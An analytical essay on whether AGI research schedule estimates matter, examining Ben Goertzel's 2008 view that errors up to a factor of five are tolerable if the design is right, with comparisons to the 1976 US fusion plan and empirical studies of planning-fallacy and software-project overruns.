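# How reliable schedule estimates for AGI research are, and whether their errors matter if the design is right

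## The argument that the design matters more than the date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Researchers trying to build it often estimate how long the next demonstration or the whole project will take, and the work often takes several times longer. Such an error can look like evidence against their whole approach. Ben Goertzel, an American computer scientist who has led AGI projects since the late 1990s, argued that it matters little if the researchers know what has to be done. In his view, they can be wrong about the time by a factor of five and still have about as good a reason to continue.

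Researchers do not agree on what would count as achieving AGI. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, notes that some researchers take AGI to mean a system that can solve every problem people can solve, while others take it to mean one that can at least attempt any problem it can represent. A few argue that AGI already exists. Wang therefore treats any claim that AGI will arrive in a certain year as a personal opinion. Goertzel (2012), in *CogPrime Overview*, took general intelligence to mean the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited resources. His estimates, however, are for "human-level" AGI, for which he had more concrete tests in mind, such as graduating from a university or writing and publishing original scientific papers.

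### Novamente, OpenCog and CogPrime

Each of Goertzel's AGI projects grew out of the one before. At a company named Webmind, a team of 45 worked on AGI prototypes between 1998 and 2001. He and several colleagues then began Novamente, which had much the same philosophy, and funded it by consulting on narrower AI tasks. In a mailing-list message, *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, Goertzel (2004) called the progress that this income allowed "massively too sluggish". Novamente remained a spare-time project until about the start of 2007, when three people began to work on it full time. In 2008 the team released large parts of the code as OpenCog, an open-source project that outsiders could join. The software later proved too slow and too hard to use, so its developers started again almost from scratch. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes the successor.

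OpenCog is a software framework with many possible uses. CogPrime, which Goertzel called OpenCogPrime in 2008, is the AGI design he wanted to build with it. It is a core design, meaning a plan of a system's main parts and how they work together, which its designers believe would yield AGI once someone had built and taught the system. The software changed several times, but the plan stayed much the same. In *what would it take to move rapidly*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that he had been refining the same design since about 1996.

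The plan combines many AI methods around a shared memory called the Atomspace. It is a network of nodes and links in which a link can join several nodes or point to another link, so it can hold facts, procedures and goals together. Several programs work on the network side by side. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draw uncertain conclusions from its contents. MOSES, an evolutionary method, generates small programs and keeps the ones that do a task best. ECAN uses a kind of internal economy to allocate processor time and determine which items stay in memory. Other processes form new concepts, look for recurring patterns, break goals into subgoals and select actions. Goertzel expects intelligence to come from close cooperation among these parts, which he calls cognitive synergy. When one process stalls, the system is meant to translate its partial result into a form that another process can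 develop further. The completed system would then learn from people somewhat as a child does, through a robot or a figure in a virtual world.

A design that depends so heavily on cooperation between its parts may produce few results until most of them exist. In 2010 Goertzel estimated that maybe 40 percent of CogPrime was implemented, "depending on how you measure it", and warned that 40 percent of a brain does not give 40 percent of a brain's abilities. The team had also chosen which parts to build first largely for their use in commercial projects. In a published talk, Goertzel (2007) had already described Novamente as maybe 40 percent complete. The two figures suggest that "percent complete" was a loose measure. They refer to different systems and perhaps to different ways of counting, so they do not prove that three years passed without progress.

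OpenCog's own project page lists PLN, the attention system (ECAN) and the evolutionary learning system (MOSES) among its "fossils", experiments that confirmed certain design ideas but "turned out to be unworkable", and whose code is no longer being developed. Yet Goertzel and colleagues kept PLN, ECAN and evolutionary learning in their design for the successor system.

### The comment of 2008

Goertzel stated his view of schedules in a comment on "Dreams of AI Design", an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 27 August 2008. Yudkowsky was a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit, and a research fellow there. His essay was about designs and hardly mentioned dates. He argued that many people who hope to program a mind mistake a feeling of understanding for a plan. They draw a box, label it something like "contemplative", and use their own minds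 to imagine what it would do. A computer can't supply the label's meaning, so the program does little when they build it. He contrasted this with Bayes's theorem, which replaces the vague idea of evidence with a calculation, and with search trees, which let a chess program find good moves without a prior concept of a good move.

In the discussion below the essay, a reader brought up Goertzel, then the institute's director of research. Yudkowsky answered that Goertzel had thought he could build AGI in a few years and still thought so, but that he himself never had. He then had to correct the claim about himself, because in 1996 he had claimed a reasonable chance of reaching the Singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, by 2005 if he had 100 million dollars a year. He told another commenter that the hard part of AI was the science nobody had yet done, and that most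 people who wanted to build AGI thought only about how hard it would be to apply techniques they already knew.

In the thread, Goertzel thought it "reasonably likely" that his design could lead to human-level AGI in something like 3 to 10 years, though he called this his best judgment and not a certainty. He said that the estimate, like all his projections, assumed adequate funding, which Webmind had briefly and Novamente and OpenCogPrime never had. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to find out whether the design was good enough. With care and without too much bad luck, he thought, $1.5 million a year might bring "amazing results" in as little as three years.

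He did not worry much about the number, he explained, because his group was working to a well-defined plan, and "the important thing is knowing what needs to be done" rather than exactly how long it will take. He did not think it mattered whether his colleagues shared his estimate. If it turned out to be off by a factor of 5, he would still consider the work roughly as worthwhile. At a factor of 10, he would seriously consider moving to brain scanning technology, quantum computing hardware, or a totally different AGI design.

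If the money had arrived in 2008, the original estimate would have put human-level AGI between 2011 and 2018. If the work took five times as long as estimated, that range would become 2023 to 2058, and if it took ten times as long, 2038 to 2108.

Goertzel did not say why he would lose patience if the work took somewhere between 5 and 10 times as long as he estimated, but his list of alternatives offers a clue. In the 2007 talk, he guessed that the rival route to AGI, which starts from an understanding of the human brain, would take until around 2040. The middle of his 2008 range is six and a half years, and five times that also ends around 2040. At ten times, his design would arrive in the 2070s, a generation after its rival. The match at 2040 may be a coincidence. But a researcher who would switch to brain scanning after a long enough delay is comparing his design with the other things he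 could do, which requires at least a rough idea of the time. The last item on the list also means that a large enough error about the schedule would reopen the choice of design.

He admitted that he had no mathematical proof that the design would work for human-level AGI at all, and no rigorous calculation to support the time estimate. He relied on his own judgment, after discussions with many knowledgeable people. "It could be a mistake," he wrote, "but it's not a naive or stupid mistake!" The missing calculation doesn't weaken his argument, because he was not asking anyone to rely on the estimate. The missing proof is a bigger problem, because if the dates can't be trusted, the case for the project has to come from the design.

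Goertzel later made that case more fully. In 2010 he argued that the computer science of the time gave good grounds to expect each part of CogPrime to work roughly as intended, and that if all the parts did, the whole should reach human-level intelligence. Several research problems, each about the size of a doctoral thesis, remained to be solved, and he trusted his experience to tell the tractable ones from the hopeless ones. The 2012 overview expands the argument into 14 claims about memory, learning, reasoning and teaching, none of which concerns how long the work would take. He wrote that a reader who accepts all the claims should probably accept the approach as viable, and that a reader who rejects one may well object to some part of the design as a result.

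### What is easier to predict than when

The 2008 comment assumes that a person can see where a project is going without seeing when it will get there. Goertzel had already said in the 2007 talk that it is a lot easier to predict what will happen than when, and gave the example that even Microsoft could not tell how long the next version of Windows would take. He still offered dates. He thought that with a concerted funding effort, computer science methods could quite possibly produce powerful AGI by 2020, a year he chose half in jest because it "has a nice ring to it". He thought his own Novamente project might get there in five years, given enough money and if everything went right.

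The Windows example is good evidence that competent engineers misjudge time, but weaker evidence that they can be sure of the result. Microsoft had released Windows before, and nobody doubted that it could do so again, whereas AGI had no earlier version. Goertzel recognized this difference in the same talk, where he called the computer science route riskier than the route through the brain because "maybe the designs we think of will fail". So the "what" that he found easy to predict in 2007 was that somebody would build AGI by one route or another. The 2008 comment depends on the stronger claim that the people on one particular project already know what to build.

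### Three premises and a conclusion

Goertzel never set his reasoning out in steps. Taken together, the talk and the comment amount to this:

1. Estimates of how long AGI work will take can be wrong by a multiple.
2. Being wrong about the time does not show that one is wrong about the design.
3. A delay of up to about five times the estimate leaves the work about as worthwhile as before.
4. So people should judge a project by its design and not by its dates.

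Conclusion (4) goes somewhat beyond what Goertzel wrote. He was explaining why he would carry on, and he knew his own design as well as anyone could. Funders and other outsiders know it less well. In 2010 he reported that wealthy people respected the project but lacked the confidence to pay for it, and that he couldn't expect them to read a 900-page book on the design. Even a funder who did read it would find a careful qualitative argument and no guarantee of success. He tentatively proposed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration striking enough to make people take AGI as seriously as the first satellite had made them take space flight.

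Hardly anyone would reject (1). An opponent would deny that it excuses inaccurate estimates, because researchers who know that such estimates tend to run short can look up how long similar work took and lengthen their own accordingly. The opponent might add that (1) is compatible with errors of a factor of five or more.

The sharpest disagreement is over (2). An opponent would say that people who really know what needs to be done also know roughly how many steps remain, so a bad miss suggests a gap in the plan, perhaps one of the labelled boxes Yudkowsky described. On this view, a missed date can count against a design without refuting it, by making success seem less likely.

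The opponent would deny (3), that the work keeps its value as years pass, since rivals may finish first and money may run out. The figure of five is also only one researcher's feeling about his own project, and he offered no calculation for it. Someone who granted all of this to Goertzel could still dispute (4), because outsiders can't reliably judge an unfinished AGI design by examining it. For them, a record of results delivered on schedule may be the best evidence available.

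## What a schedule estimate claims, and how to measure its error

To measure an estimate's error, one has to know what its author claimed. People use the word "estimate" for at least four kinds of claim: a likely duration, a best case, a duration that depends on a condition, and a target, which is a date that a group commits itself to. Goertzel's 2010 budget for OpenCog contains the first three. He bet that a funded team could build an early, childlike AGI in five years, thought it might take only three, and made both figures depend on a donor's money. The US Congress set a target in 1980, when it called for a demonstration fusion power plant by 2000.

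### Likely durations, best cases, targets and conditions

Work should overrun its median duration, the one it has an even chance of beating, about half the time. It will usually overrun its most likely duration more often, because a project can run many years late but can't finish many years early, which usually makes the most likely duration shorter than the median. Suppose a project has an even chance of finishing within five years, and about a two-in-three chance of taking between half and twice that long. If the possible durations follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve in the logarithm of the time), the most likely duration is about three years and the average is about 6.4. A researcher who honestly reports the most likely duration will then overrun about three times in four. Frequent overruns are therefore a sign of optimism only if the researcher meant the median.

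Work should rarely finish sooner than its best-case estimate, so finishing later is normal. In 2008, Goertzel hoped for amazing results within three years. That was a best case, so three years without them would not have proved him wrong, even if he had received the funding. A best-case estimate is bad if the work could never have finished that soon, or if projects often finish sooner. One project's outcome rarely shows whether either is true. If researchers give their best cases a one-in-ten chance, someone can collect many of these estimates and check whether about a tenth of the projects finished in time.

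A target is a date a group decides to aim for, and the group may not expect to meet it. A manager may choose a date the team has a one-in-five chance of meeting, because a tight date keeps the team moving or wins over a legislature. Missing a target is a forecasting error only if the group also thought it was likely to meet the date.

An estimate that the work will take five years with $25 million applies only if the money comes. If it never comes, the estimate should count as neither right nor wrong. If it comes late, the five years should start when it arrives.

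### The error factor

The error factor for finished work is the actual duration divided by the estimated duration, both counted from the day of the estimate. If a researcher expects a job to take two years, the error factor is 2 if it takes four years and 0.5 if it takes one. A ratio is more useful than a difference because a one-year delay is large for a two-month job but small for a 20-year one. If one project takes twice as long as expected and another takes half as long, the ordinary average of their error factors is 1.25, which wrongly suggests a tendency to overrun. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 1, correctly indicating no overall tendency to overrun or finish early.

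The error factor of an unfinished project isn't known yet, but if someone estimated *D* years and *t* years have passed without the milestone, it will be at least *t*/*D*. This minimum, called the open error factor, grows until the milestone arrives. A value below 1 only means that the deadline is still ahead. Anyone who studies only finished projects leaves out many of the worst errors, including those of projects that will never finish.

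The time counted against each estimate runs from the date it was given, even if the researcher later gives a new one. According to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020), Goertzel expected human-level AGI in 5 to 20 years. By December 2026 the open error factor of that estimate was about 1.3 against the short end and 0.3 against the long end, which looks much better than the result for his 2008 estimate.

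### The 2008 estimate after 18 years

Goertzel estimated that his design would take 3 to 10 years to reach human-level AGI. By December 2026, about 18.3 years later, no system based on it had done so. Researchers who think that AGI already exists are referring to other systems, which can't show whether his estimate was right.

| Reading of the estimate | Due | Open error factor, December 2026 | Factor of 5 | Factor of 10 |
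|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short end, 3 years | 2011 | 6.1 | 2023 | 2038 |
| Middle, 6.5 years | 2015 | 2.8 | 2041 | 2073 |
| Long end, 10 years | 2018 | 1.8 | 2058 | 2108 |

Goertzel said that an error of 10, but not of 5, would make him reconsider. The table shows that this committed him to little. The error will reach 10 in 2038 if counted from the short end, but only in 2108, well beyond his likely lifespan, if counted from the long end. A critic and a supporter could therefore apply his rule to the same facts and disagree by 70 years about when it takes effect.

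However, he wrote about finding out that the estimate was wrong, which he could do before the time had passed. A later estimate gives an interim error, which is the years already gone plus the years that now seem to remain, divided by the original estimate. In 2020, about 12 years after the comment, he thought that AGI was another 5 to 20 years away. That was a forecast for AGI in general, but if it also held for his own design, the total would be about 17 to 32 years. The error would then be 5.6 to 10.6 against the short end of the 2008 range, which is above his limit of 5, and 1.7 to 3.2 against the long end, which is below it. So his revised view didn't show whether he should reconsider either. Against the middle of the range, the error would be 2.6 to 4.9, just within the limit.

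A forecaster who is very unsure should give a wide range, so the width alone is not a fault. The problem is that Goertzel based a stopping rule on the range without choosing a point within it.

### Whether the money ever came

These figures treat the 2008 estimate as a plain prediction of a date, but Goertzel made it conditional on adequate funding, so it was a claim about what a funded project could achieve.

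An estimate that assumes funding can be much shorter than the actual wait for a result. Suppose a funded team would need five years, and each year there is a one-in-ten chance that a funder appears. The average wait for funding is about ten years, so the result will arrive after about 15 years on average. "Five years with funding" would be accurate, but someone who read it as a completion date would be wrong by a factor of three on average.

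Such a defence works only if the condition is definite, and in 2008 it was not, because Goertzel didn't say how much funding was adequate. The two budgets in his comment come to $4.5 million over three years and $100 million over ten, though he had somewhat different results in mind for each.

His 2010 budget was much more exact. He wanted about ten AI programmers, five programmers to make OpenCog run efficiently across many machines, five people for robotics and five for a virtual world. A system administrator, two testers, a project manager and someone to maintain the documentation brought the team to 30, and he, his longtime collaborator Cassio Pennachin and a business manager made it 33. At an average of $130,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost about $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office. Five years would cost $25 million.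 He thought the total would be $35 million in Silicon Valley, about $13 million in a cheaper country such as Brazil or China, and perhaps $10 million with fewer Americans on the team.

For this money he expected an "AGI toddler", an early system that people could then teach. He wanted it to respond appropriately to the instruction "Build me something surprising out of blocks." That is a much earlier milestone than the human-level AGI of the 2008 comment, so his five-year estimate for the toddler doesn't replace his estimate of 3 to 10 years for human-level AGI. Five years was his best guess, but he thought the toddler could take three, or seven or eight. Even if it took seven or eight, he was sure that progress within three to five years would be dramatic enough for anyone to see.

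His condition required a team working together full time for years, as well as money. He thought at least about half the team should already have worked on OpenCog or Novamente, because newcomers would lose too much time learning the system.

OpenCog had nothing like this in 2010. Goertzel had almost secured funding to pay a handful of people for two years, some graduate students at Xiamen University were using the software in robots, and Novamente paid for a little work through its commercial projects. Ten years later, according to Mind Matters, he still named lack of funding as one of the main obstacles. In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues quoted his remark that Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, would be far better funded if he had thought of inventing Bitcoin.

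Some money did come later through SingularityNET, which Goertzel heads. *Grants for developing AI code in MeTTa language* (Goertzel, 2024) invited programmers to apply for grants to work on parts of Hyperon. A few months later, *SingularityNET awards $1 million in global AI grants* (Knowles, 2025) reported that just over $1 million had gone to 16 projects. The recipients came from nine countries, and each project received around $65,000 on average, half of what Goertzel had budgeted in 2010 for one employee for one year.

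The condition therefore seems to have gone unmet until at least 2020. The evidence is mostly Goertzel's own word, and someone looking for donors has a reason to call current funding inadequate. Whether the condition has been met since 2020 is less certain. The grants may be only part of what SingularityNET has spent on Hyperon, and without yearly accounts an outsider can't tell how close the total has come to $5 million a year.

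Webmind is a problem for the view that only money was missing. By Goertzel's own account, it was well funded for a short time, and its team was larger than the one he budgeted for in 2010, yet it produced only prototypes and no system with a toddler's abilities. He could fairly answer that three years were too few and that the design was at an early stage. Goertzel and colleagues also blame the computing technology of the time. But in 2010 he believed that existing computers were good enough for his design, and by 2020 he named unsuitable computing infrastructure as an obstacle alongside money. A condition that a forecaster discovers after the fact may be real, but it shouldn't count in scoring the earlier estimate.

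A condition can also fail because there is too much money. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported a survey of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference, who estimated when milestones would arrive "without New Funding". Of these, 42 percent expected an AGI that could pass the Turing test, which requires passing for a human in conversation, in 10 to 20 years. AI companies have since raised enormous sums, so the condition failed, but the estimates can still be partly scored. Extra money should speed up the work, so if a milestone came late anyway, the respondents were too optimistic, whereas an early arrival might be due to the money. Goertzel's own estimates assumed more money than he had, so a late result is little evidence against him, but an early one would have shown that he had asked for more than he needed.

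### A fusion plan with five budgets

American fusion researchers faced the same difficulty in the 1970s. They wanted to say when fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, could supply electricity, but they didn't know what Congress would pay. In the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), a task force under Stephen Dean drew up five programs, called Logics, each with its own pace of spending.

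| Program | Pace | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in billions of 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | No total |
| Logic II | Moderate growth | About 2005 | 16.2 |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | About 1993 | 14.8 |
| Logic V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

A faster program could cost less in total. Logic IV was the cheapest because it would pay for fewer years of operations, but it required up to $1.3 billion in a single year, compared with about $1.0 billion for Logic III and $0.9 billion for Logic II.

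The planners also separated the effect of funding from the effect of research results. On the Logic III budget, good results would bring the plant forward to 1995, and disappointing ones would delay it until 2005. The planners scheduled reviews at which they would rate the physics and the engineering as good, fair or poor, and then decide whether to build the next machine, wait or reassess the approach. They would first review the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber that was then the leading design, in 1979, and its rivals in 1982 and 1985. Goertzel's rule for reconsidering his design did not include review dates.

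According to Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, the administration chose a slower and cheaper pace. Congress disliked the delay and wrote the target of 2000 into law, but never appropriated the authorized money. In 1978 dollars, the program received about $4.5 billion from fiscal year 1978 to fiscal year 1998, according to Rowberg's table of appropriations, while Logic III required $15.5 billion over the same period and even Logic II required about $10.9 billion. The planners had published the budget that their prediction of 1998 depended on, so readers can see why the prediction can't be scored.

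Funding fell short of the plan again in the 1990s. Dean's *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) describes an advisory committee's proposal for a demonstration plant by 2025, with a budget growing from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996. Congress provided $244 million in 1996. Paz-Soldan's *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* also blames "sub-critical" funding for much of the delay. Paz-Soldan directs Columbia University's fusion research center, and Dean led an organization that promotes fusion, so both had an interest in larger budgets. They may be right that low funding delayed fusion, but the shortfall is not evidence that the plant would have opened on time with full funding.

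The early history of fusion research gives some reason for doubt. In the early 1950s, the Princeton physicist Lyman Spitzer planned to learn within four years whether controlled fusion was possible, and to have something close to a prototype reactor running within a decade. According to the Institute for Progress's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), American funding rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958. Progress stayed slow because the hot gas escaped the magnetic fields meant to hold it much faster than theory predicted. A 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* argued that scientists still didn't know whether controlled fusion could do useful work on Earth.

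Congress did pay for one large machine in the 1976 plan, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor. The planners expected it to operate in mid-1981, five years after they wrote. It produced its first plasma, or hot ionized gas, in 1982, which gives an error factor between 1.1 and 1.3. Its designers had built it to reach breakeven, the point at which fusion releases as much energy as the heating puts in, but it closed in 1997 without doing so. According to Rowberg, the best ratio of fusion energy to heating energy that the largest tokamaks had achieved by 2000 was about 0.6.

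Takeda (2023) found that fusion researchers' expectations worsened after the 1980s until, in 2006, a demonstration seemed 29.2 years away, and then improved. Takeda told Gizmodo that scientists had put fusion 28.3 years away two decades earlier and now put it 17.8 years away. Adding the 20 years that had passed to the remaining 17.8 gives 37.8 years, so the interim score is 37.8 divided by 28.3, or about 1.3. That is a modest error for a field known for always being 30 years from success. However, the score relies on the latest forecasts being right. Unless all those scientists assumed the same funding, it also reflects government decisions as well as forecasting mistakes.

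### What makes an estimate checkable

The 1976 plan was much easier to judge than the 2008 comment because it stated a condition. Fusion Power Associates' *Magnetic Confinement Fusion Program Plan Posted* (2021) calls in part for new plans of the same kind, with dated milestones, points at which to choose between designs, and detailed costs.

A checkable estimate also needs a defined result and a probability. People define "human-level AGI" in several ways, and "amazing results" is undefined. The toddler with its blocks is a clearer test, though people could disagree about whether what it built was surprising. "Reasonably likely" could mean 60 percent or 90 percent, and a missed date would count much more heavily against a 90 percent estimate.

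Finally, someone other than the forecaster should decide whether the result has been achieved, because even a numerical milestone leaves room for argument. Rowberg put the best ratio at 0.6, while Dean wrote that the three largest tokamaks had achieved conditions "approximating" breakeven.

Goertzel could have met these requirements in 2010 with a few more sentences. He could have written that a team of 33, with $5 million a year and enough experienced members, had a 60 percent chance of building the toddler within five years. Outside researchers could have agreed in advance to write 20 block-building tasks, keep them secret until the system was ready, and judge whether it passed. Some fusion companies now accept similar terms. Paz-Soldan describes a federal program that pays them only when they reach defined technical targets, so the government has to decide whether they have.

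## How far software and research estimates miss

Goertzel's argument starts from the premise that estimates of AGI work can be wrong by a multiple. AGI projects are a poor test of this, because there have been few of them and researchers don't agree that any has succeeded. But researchers have compared thousands of completed ordinary projects with their original estimates, and the results show how often estimates for work that others have done before are wrong by a factor of two, five or ten.

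Goertzel estimated calendar time, but many studies measure effort (the hours people work) or cost. Although the three tend to rise together, a manager can meet a deadline by hiring more people, and a project can finish late at no extra cost because its staff were busy elsewhere. Cost overruns are therefore only indirect evidence of delays.

### Student theses and everyday tasks

The "planning fallacy" is people's tendency to expect their own task to go faster than similar tasks have gone. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honors thesis course and asked when they would submit their theses. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as poorly as possible.

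The 33 students who finished had predicted they would need 33.9 days on average, with a best case of 27.4 and a worst case of 48.6. They took 55.5 days on average, 1.6 times their prediction and a week longer than their worst case. These averages understate the whole group's delays because four other students still hadn't submitted when the records ended two semesters later. Only 30 percent of the students finished by the date they had thought most accurate, and fewer than half by their worst-case date. Still, students who expected to take longer than their classmates usually did (the correlation was 0.77), so estimates can be useful for comparing tasks even if nearly all of them are too short.

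Students also underestimated how long smaller tasks would take. In a second study, they named a piece of schoolwork and a private task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. The schoolwork took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and the private tasks took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. The students had been 70 to 74 percent sure of their dates, but met only about 40 percent of them. Telling some students in advance that the researchers would check their predictions made no difference, so a wish to impress the researchers probably doesn't explain the optimism.

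In a third study, students thought aloud while predicting. About 71 percent of their thoughts concerned how they would do the work, 7 percent past experience, and 3 percent what might go wrong. Asking people to imagine trouble may not be enough to change this. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000), participants described pessimistic scenarios but disregarded them when making their predictions.

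The students in the third study remembered missing earlier dates but blamed temporary and specific causes. A researcher may likewise blame one delay on a lack of money and the next on unsuitable computers. Each explanation may be correct, but the researcher can still fail to notice that something usually goes wrong. Buehler and colleagues found that outside observers, by contrast, overestimated how long other people would take.

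These tasks were small and familiar, and the average error factor was below 2. Some large construction projects have missed by more. In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to be complete in early 1963, but it opened in 1973. In 1969, the mayor of Montreal announced a stadium with a retractable roof for the 1976 Olympics, but the roof was not in place until 1989. Both projects took nearly three times as long as planned. They are famous because they went so wrong, which makes them weak evidence of the usual error.

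### Software projects

Software is a better comparison with AGI, and companies have kept records of software projects for decades. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, compared ten surveys and concluded that 60 to 80 percent of projects overran their estimated effort or schedule. Only one survey gave the average delay. Its 72 projects, in 23 large American organizations, lasted 10.5 months on average and overran their schedules by an average of 22 percent. Only 4 percent finished early. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) lists the worst schedule overrun in the same survey as 525 percent, meaning the project took more than six times as long as planned.

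The delays were longer at Landmark Graphics, a software company in Houston. Little (2006) analyzed the company's project records in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the 106 projects took on average twice as long as estimated, and the worst took about 6.7 times as long. These figures may reflect the habits of a single company.

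Effort errors are usually smaller. Moløkken and Jørgensen put the average overrun in effort and cost at 30 to 40 percent. Jørgensen's later summary, *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (2014), gave about 30 percent and found little improvement since the 1980s. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's *Time Predictions* (2018) reviewed studies from many fields and found a typical error of 20 to 30 percent, with no general tendency to underestimate. People often overestimate small jobs, but the median overrun for software projects of at least 100 work-hours was about 20 percent.

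A much larger figure comes from the Standish Group, a consultancy that reported on software failures in 1994. One review by Moløkken and Jørgensen cites its average cost overrun as 89 percent, while another, *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, cites it as 189 percent. The two numbers would agree if the average project cost 189 percent of its estimate. The consultancy refused to explain how it chose its sample, and its questionnaire apparently had no way to record a project that finished under budget. Both reviews give good reasons not to rely on the figure.

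The largest of these studies, by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, concerns cost. It covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate because of a few very large overruns. The worst was on a minor job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, about 280 times as much.

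The researchers found that overruns above a factor of two follow a power law. The chance that a project costs more than *x* times its estimate falls slowly, in proportion to *x* to the power −1.3. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the fitted curve implies that about one in eight cost more than ten times their estimate. Under a normal distribution (a bell curve), an overrun that far from the average would almost never happen. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* describes a comparison in which only 18 percent of IT projects ran more than 50 percent over budget, but those went over by an average of 453 percent. These overruns alone would raise the average overrun across all the projects by about 80 percentage points.

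Schedule overruns have a thinner tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had schedule data for 962 projects and fitted a power law to those that took at least 1.08 times as long as planned. The curve implies that about 24 percent of that group took more than twice as long as planned, 3 percent more than five times, and 0.6 percent more than ten times.

| Study | Sample | Measure | Typical actual ÷ estimate | Worst |
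|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buehler and colleagues | 33 finished student theses | Calendar time | 1.6 (from averages) | Four more theses unfinished |
| Survey in Moløkken and Jørgensen | 72 software projects | Calendar time | 1.2 (mean) | About 6.3 |
| Little | 106 software projects | Calendar time | 2.0 (mean) | About 6.7 |
| Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen | Software projects of 100+ hours | Effort | 1.2 (median) | Not given |
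| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 4,677 IT projects | Cost | 1.0 (median), 1.8 (mean) | 280 |

Estimates for ordinary work are therefore sometimes wrong by a multiple, but a factor of five in calendar time is rare. A software team that took five times as long as planned would be among the worst few percent, so Goertzel was willing to accept an error well outside the normal range. The real range is probably somewhat wider than these studies show, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out terminated projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms they approached agreed to share data. Firms with poor records may have been less willing to do so.

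### Whether estimates improve as the work proceeds

A team might expect its estimates to improve as it learns more about the job. The software engineer Barry Boehm illustrated this idea in 1981 with a diagram later known as the "cone of uncertainty". According to an article in Communications of the ACM, early estimates range from four times the actual result to a quarter of it, and the range narrows as the team decides what to build and how.

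According to Leanpub's *The Cone of Uncertainty*, Boehm explained in a footnote that he had chosen the diagram's ranges subjectively, as limits he thought would hold 80 percent of the time, but many readers took the diagram for a summary of data. Little examined real projects at Landmark and found that the range of uncertainty stayed nearly the same from beginning to end. McConnell, who had made the diagram popular, describes it in *Cone of Uncertainty* (2018) as the best-case reduction in error. On that reading, a team can work for years without its estimates improving much.

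The Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021), a reanalysis of 882 estimates for 121 Landmark projects, explains that errors narrow as a project proceeds partly because of arithmetic. A team that has worked for eight years can't sensibly estimate a total of less than eight. Once a fraction *p* of the actual duration has passed, the estimate must be at least *p* times that duration, so it can't be too low by more than a factor of 1/*p*. That limit is 2 at the halfway point and 1.25 when 80 percent of the time has passed.

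Late in a project, estimates of the remaining work can still be far off even when estimates of the total are close. Suppose a project will take ten years, and after eight the team thinks it needs three more months. Its estimate of the total is 8.25 years, which is too low by a factor of only 1.2. But the remaining work will take two years, eight times as long as the team expects. A funder deciding whether to pay for the rest needs to know how long the remaining work will take.

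The limit of 1/*p* also doesn't help a team that can't tell how far along it is. Goertzel's figure of 40 percent for CogPrime, for example, was the share of the design that existed, and the rest could have taken any length of time. In a recent Leiden University thesis on software overruns, Pluutus recommends that teams reassess the remaining work after using 75 percent of the estimated effort, and again at 90 percent. A team knows how many hours it has spent, so it can follow this rule without guessing how much of the work is complete.

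### How an unbiased estimate can miss by a multiple

An estimate can miss by a lot even when it isn't optimistic. Suppose a project's duration follows a lognormal distribution and a researcher correctly estimates its median. The likely size of the miss then depends on *s*, the standard deviation of the duration's natural logarithm. If *s* is 0.5, the work has about a two-in-three chance of taking between 0.6 and 1.6 times the median. If *s* is 1, that range widens to between 0.4 and 2.7 times the median.

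The mean duration is *m* × exp(*s*²/2). The work has a one-in-ten chance of taking longer than *m* × exp(1.28*s*), the 90th percentile, because a tenth of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above its center. The chance of taking more than *k* times the median is the share of that curve more than ln(*k*)/*s* standard deviations above its center.

| Spread *s* | Mean ÷ median | 90th percentile ÷ median | Chance of more than 5 times the median | Chance of more than 10 times |
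|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.9 | 0.06% | Almost none |
| 1.0 | 1.65 | 3.6 | 5% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 3.08 | 6.8 | 14% | 6% |

An unbiased researcher will sometimes miss by a factor of five, but only if the work is very uncertain. At a spread of 0.5, a miss that large is so unlikely that bias or a misunderstanding of the work would explain it better. At 1.5, about one project in seven would miss by that much through bad luck alone.

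The Landmark estimates seem to have been biased low, with a modest spread in the errors. If the estimates had been true medians, a mean error factor of 2.0 would require a spread of about 1.2. The worst of 106 projects would then typically take about 18 times its estimate, far more than the 6.7 in the records. A median error factor of about 1.7 and a spread of about 0.55 fit both the mean and the worst case better. This rough calculation from two published figures suggests that the company could have corrected much of its error by multiplying its estimates by 1.7.

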